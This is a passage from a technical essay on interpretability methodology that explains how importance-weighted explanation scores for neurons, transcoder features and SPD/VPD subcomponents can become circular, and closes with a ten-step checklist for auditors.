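The difference form doesn't help if the researcher used the scoring texts to choose the description. Suppose an explainer writes 100 useless descriptions of neuron C. Each has a true N of 0.030 nats, equal to D, and the researcher measures each N with an independent standard error of 0.002. On average, the lowest of the 100 measurements is 0.025 nats, which is 2.5 standard errors too low. The description with that measurement appears to prevent 0.005 nats of damage and scores 0.17. This error always raises the score, so it accumulates across components. On fresh texts, the same description scores zero on average. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's pass rate for Pythia's parameters fell from 12.0% to 5.0% on fresh text, probably for this reason.

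Choosing components has the same problem. Some of the largest measured effects are overestimates caused by chance in the sample, so the researcher should measure the chosen components again on new texts. For example, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 for every gradient, intervention and estimate.

Chen and colleagues separated the data further by selecting transcoder features on IOI and a task about Python documentation, then evaluating the descriptions on 2 million Wikipedia sentences. This prevents shared errors, but a description can fit a feature on Wikipedia and fail on the IOI prompts where the feature had its effect. Evaluating descriptions on new prompts from the tasks used for selection avoids both problems.

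### Shared units

Some studies measure effects inside a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the network's MLP blocks. Ablating a feature there shows how much the replacement model depends on it. But the replacement model lacks whatever the features fail to capture, so the measured importance of that remainder is zero by construction, however much of the original network's behaviour depends on it.

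A replacement model can also contain effects that the original network doesn't have. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced all four MLP blocks of a 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders. They trained some transcoders on activations from the original model and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Both kinds learned to match the model's final output. The table shows how much loss they added in each setting, in nats:

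| Transcoders trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

The transcoders in the bottom row had learned to correct one another's errors. A feature that does this can have a large effect in the replacement model even though the original network doesn't have those errors. An importance weight based on that effect would result from the transcoders, and we would learn nothing about the original network from a good description of the feature.

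To detect the problem, an auditor can measure a sample of features in both models and look for features that matter only in the replacement. The remedy is to make every intervention in the original network. For a sparse-autoencoder feature with activation a and direction d, the researcher changes the real activation x to

x − a·d

and leaves everything else in place, including the part of x that the autoencoder can't rebuild. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* ablates features in this way. For a transcoder, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the real output of the MLP block.

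Intervening in the original network doesn't remove all of the units' influence. The autoencoder still determines which direction the researcher subtracts, and splitting one feature into several can change the weights. Noël found that measuring each feature only at its most active token can also change them.

### Chosen behaviour

Researchers like to study tasks they already partly understand, because they can check new results against earlier ones. Indirect object identification (IOI), for example, became a standard test after researchers identified the attention heads that perform it in GPT-2 small. But the components involved in a well-studied task are also most likely to have good descriptions, so weighting explanation scores by each component's effect on that task makes the whole network look well understood.

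Suppose a task depends on neurons A and B for 0.010 and 0.020 nats, and on C for 0.001. The weighted mean is then 0.81 instead of 0.26. The score is high because the chosen task barely uses C, the badly described neuron, and this can happen even if every measurement is accurate and the scores and weights come from separate texts.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a choice of this kind to show that their method could help people edit a model. They changed one component so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". They call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few of the model's components seemed to handle only emoticons. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but importance weights based on emoticons would go mostly to those components, whose role was obvious from the start.

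The choice of task can also change how large the difference between two methods appears. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2 2B, choosing 100 feature occurrences by attribution instead of by activation lowered the KL divergence from the original model by 0.51 on IOI (1.25 to 0.74), but by only 0.07 on the Python documentation task (0.43 to 0.36).

The remedy is to choose the tasks before looking at any descriptions or effects, preferably by a rule such as drawing ten at random from an existing benchmark. The researcher then reports the weighted mean for each task as well as the average across tasks. Adding a sample of ordinary text is useful because nobody selected it for being easy to explain. Tasks added later can still be interesting, but their results should appear separately.

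### Learned weights

Instead of measuring each component's effect, a researcher can train a second network to predict which components matter on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) does this while also learning the components themselves. It writes each of a network's parameter matrices as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is called a subcomponent. It measures how much of one direction v is in the matrix's input and adds a proportional amount of one direction u to the output.

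A causal importance function gives every subcomponent a number g from 0 to 1 on each input. This number determines how far the subcomponent can shrink during training. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1, so the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the network has to work with the subcomponent fully present, partly present or absent. An importance of 0.95 allows a reduction of up to 5%.

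Training minimises three kinds of loss together:

- **Faithfulness** penalises any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original parameters.
- **Reconstruction** penalises any change in the network's output when the subcomponents shrink by random amounts. For language models, the measure is KL divergence.
- **Minimality** is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, with p greater than zero, so it pushes every importance towards zero.

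The minimality loss keeps the function from giving everything an importance of 1, which would reconstruct the output perfectly, and the reconstruction loss keeps it from giving everything an importance of 0. The learned values therefore depend on how the researcher balances the two losses. SPD illustrates this with a toy network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. A single function needed many subcomponents when minimality had too little weight, while too much weight pushed the importances far below 1 and split one matrix into too many parts.

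In SPD, each subcomponent has its own very small importance network, which uses only that subcomponent's response to the input. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to their language model as VPD, which uses a single transformer to rate all 38,912 subcomponents at every token. This transformer takes the activations that enter each of the model's 24 decomposed matrices and can use both earlier and later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model whose parts it rates.

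VPD makes two main changes to the losses. An adversarial reconstruction loss searches for the values of r that cause the largest reconstruction error, because random values rarely come close to the worst case. A frequency penalty favors splitting a subcomponent that has several unrelated functions into separate subcomponents.

#### How these weights become circular

The subcomponents and the importance function are trained together, so each adapts to the other. The minimality loss changes the subcomponents until the importance function can assign them low importances, and the function then rates the subcomponents it helped to create.

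The descriptions can depend on the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. The evidence for each label included up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent's importance exceeded 0.1. When they studied individual subcomponents, they noticed that some labels left out an important part of the subcomponent's role. For instance, two labels omitted the fact that their subcomponents act mostly just after the first token of a text.

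Their interpretability score comes from intruder detection, which doesn't use the labels. A language model receives several passages in which a subcomponent is important and one in which it isn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Ignoring importances below 0.1 greatly improved the scores, making them about as good as those of ordinary transcoders. It hardly affected reconstruction, raising the loss from 2.94 to 2.95 nats.

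If a researcher also used the learned importances as weights, the same function would determine the evidence for the label, the test passages and the weight, so any mistake in it would affect all three. Suppose the function detects only the tokens that carry 20% of neuron C's effect, and a label written from those tokens scores 0.9 on them. If the researcher measures C's effect only at these tokens, C's weight is 0.006 nats and the weighted mean is 0.88. If the researcher measures it at every token, C's weight is 0.030 nats, the label covers only 18% of C's effect, and the weighted mean is 0.24.

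Even when training works well, learned importances mostly indicate whether a subcomponent is needed, not how much the loss would rise without it. If one subcomponent prevents 0.001 nats of loss on half of all tokens and another prevents 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the second has 20 times the average effect, but averaging the importances would give it a fiftieth of the first one's weight.

The other limitation concerns redundancy. If either of two subcomponents is enough, training doesn't determine which one gets an importance of 1 and which gets 0, because the losses are equally low either way. Two subcomponents that cancel each other's effects both count as important, even though removing them together does no harm.

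#### How the authors test them

Toy networks provide the clearest test because researchers know their mechanisms in advance. One network compresses five inputs into two dimensions, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per input. SPD used exactly five of its 20 available subcomponents. Their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly (average cosine similarity 1.000), and their sizes were within about 1% of the true values.

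A language model has no such answer key. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply its subcomponents by different values and measure the loss:

| Subcomponents multiplied by | Loss (nats) | Equivalent to training on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% of the compute |
| 1, so that all stay intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random values that the importances allow | 2.84 | 27% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
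| The importance itself | 2.99 | 9% |

The importances therefore identify a fairly small set of subcomponents (205 per token on average, out of about 10,000 in use) that preserves much of the model's behaviour. But the fourth row is still 0.23 nats worse than the original. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn against relying on the last two rows, because a decomposition trained with these measures as losses could do almost perfectly on them without capturing any more of the model's computation.

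Their most important test uses a new adversary, which changes the subcomponents only within the range that their importances allow. The more steps it takes, the more damage it finds:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output completely. This can happen even if the importances are right. The unused parts of a network each add a little noise, which normally cancels, but an adversary could remove only the parts that push the output one way. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch.

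The evaluation also uses a new adversary instead of the one from training, because the decomposition might have learned to trap the old one in a poor solution. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.57 with the old adversary and 0.93 with a new one. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure this problem alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the adversary on a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this prediction, which left 150 subcomponents when training included an adversary and only six when it didn't.

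| Remaining subcomponents | Importances used as multipliers | Random values | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | below 0.05% |

The selection of six subcomponents passes the test it was trained for but fails an independent one. The subcomponents look like a neat explanation, with four in a pathway for "female" and two in another for pronouns. But they predict "her" more confidently than the original model does, which is a warning sign because the selection has left out whatever normally favours other words.

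Retraining from different random starting values tests whether the units are stable. For each subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with about 0.13 before training and 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. A new run therefore gives substantially different units, and so different weights. But the number of subcomponents in use stayed at 6,500–7,000 when the number available varied by a factor of eight, so VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects transcoders.

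#### What to do with learned importances

As with attribution, the safest use of learned importance is to choose which subcomponents to measure. The researcher then removes each chosen subcomponent from its matrix in the original network, runs the network on fresh text, and uses the measured effect as the subcomponent's weight. Measuring a random sample of subcomponents with zero learned importance shows how much the importance function missed.

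Bushnaq and colleagues ran direct tests like this on a few subcomponents. Removing one from the last attention layer changed the model's top pronoun prediction for the princess from "her" to "his". In an earlier layer, removing one subcomponent greatly reduced the attention that tokens paid to recent text, while removing any other subcomponent of the same kind had little effect.

### Faults and choices

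Researchers can remove the faults described so far by using separate data, intervening in the original network, fixing tasks in advance and measuring effects. They must still choose an output measure, a set of inputs, a replacement value, the units and a way to divide credit.

More data can't make these choices. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves this for the choice of intervention, using the following argument. Let F(x) be the output for activations x, and let ζ be a direction in which the observed activations never vary. Now define another function,

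F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the observed activations. F and F′ agree on every observed activation, so no statistic of those activations and outputs can tell them apart. But if an intervention moves the activations by ū on average, its effects under F and F′ differ by ū·ζ, which can be any number.

The problem occurs in practice. Each group of prompts in the paper's evaluation had at most eleven members, so its activations varied in at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering intervention lay outside those dimensions. Running the real network or calculating its gradients does determine the intervention's effect, but only once someone has specified the intervention.

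Ablating parameters requires choices of its own, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it avoids choosing a replacement value for activations. Shrinking a subcomponent towards zero treats zero as the neutral value for parameters, and the researcher also chooses the range of permitted reductions.

#### Are all importance weights circular?

A sceptic could argue that these unavoidable choices make every importance weight circular. Choosing an output measure requires a view of which behaviour matters, and designing a counterfactual requires a theory of what information the network uses. For example, swapping the names in an IOI sentence gives weight only to components that carry information about names. The researcher then tests the theory that the network copies names on components selected using that same theory. An earlier measurement of importance couldn't justify the choice, because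 that measurement depended on choices too.

An importance measure that depends on a choice is not circular unless that choice depends on the result. Statisticians who calculate a consumer price index have to choose which goods to include and how to weight them. A different basket would give a different inflation rate, but the index is circular only if the prices it is meant to summarise determine the basket. "The KL divergence caused by mean ablation on this text" is likewise a convention, and it stays the same regardless of the descriptions' content or scores. A convention can be a bad match for the question, but justifying it doesn't require another importance measurement, so the regress stops there.

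The strongest evidence for this reply is that neuron descriptions can fail tests based on the concepts they mention. Huang and colleagues built tasks around the concepts in OpenAI's neuron descriptions, and on most of these tasks, neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones.

But the reply works only if the researcher fixed the conventions before seeing the scores. Four output measures, four replacement values and three collections of text give 48 possible weighted means, and reporting only the highest would make the weights depend on the scores. The claim must also include the convention. In the three-neuron example, zero ablation raised the weighted mean from 0.26 to 0.41 by inflating one neuron's effect. "The score is 0.26 under mean ablation" isn't circular, but nothing in the network makes mean ablation the right convention for every purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues reach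 a similar view about how much adversarial damage a decomposition should withstand. They have no fully satisfying answer and suggest considering which ablations people want to make.

### A checklist for auditors

1. **Check the order of decisions.** Find a dated record of the tasks, output measure, replacement value and components. If the researcher chose any of them after seeing scores, ask for the results of the alternatives.
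2. **Shuffle the descriptions.** Give each component another component's description and rerun the code that calculates the weights. No weight should change.
3. **Spoil one description.** Replace the description of the most important component with a useless one. The weighted mean should fall by that component's share of the weight times the drop in its score.
4. **Trace every text.** List the texts used to write descriptions, select them, convert predictions to activations, choose components, measure effects and calculate scores. The final scoring texts shouldn't appear in any of the first four steps. Look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.
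5. **Exchange the halves.** For correlation or detection scores, recalculate the weighted mean with weights and scores from different halves of the data. For substitution scores, check instead that the researcher summed D and N on the same texts before dividing.
6. **Return to the original network.** Ablate the most important components and a random sample of the others there, and compare the effects with the published weights. Check that the total includes the remainder.
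7. **Choose other tasks.** Have someone who hasn't seen the descriptions pick several, and recalculate the weighted mean for each.
8. **Retrain any learned weights.** Use a new random start and a different minimality penalty. Test the result with a new adversary, and directly ablate some components with an importance of zero.
9. **Change the judge.** If the same model wrote and scored the descriptions, rescore the most important ones with a model from another developer or with people.
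10. **Change the convention.** Repeat the calculation with a second output measure and a second replacement value, and publish all the weighted means together.
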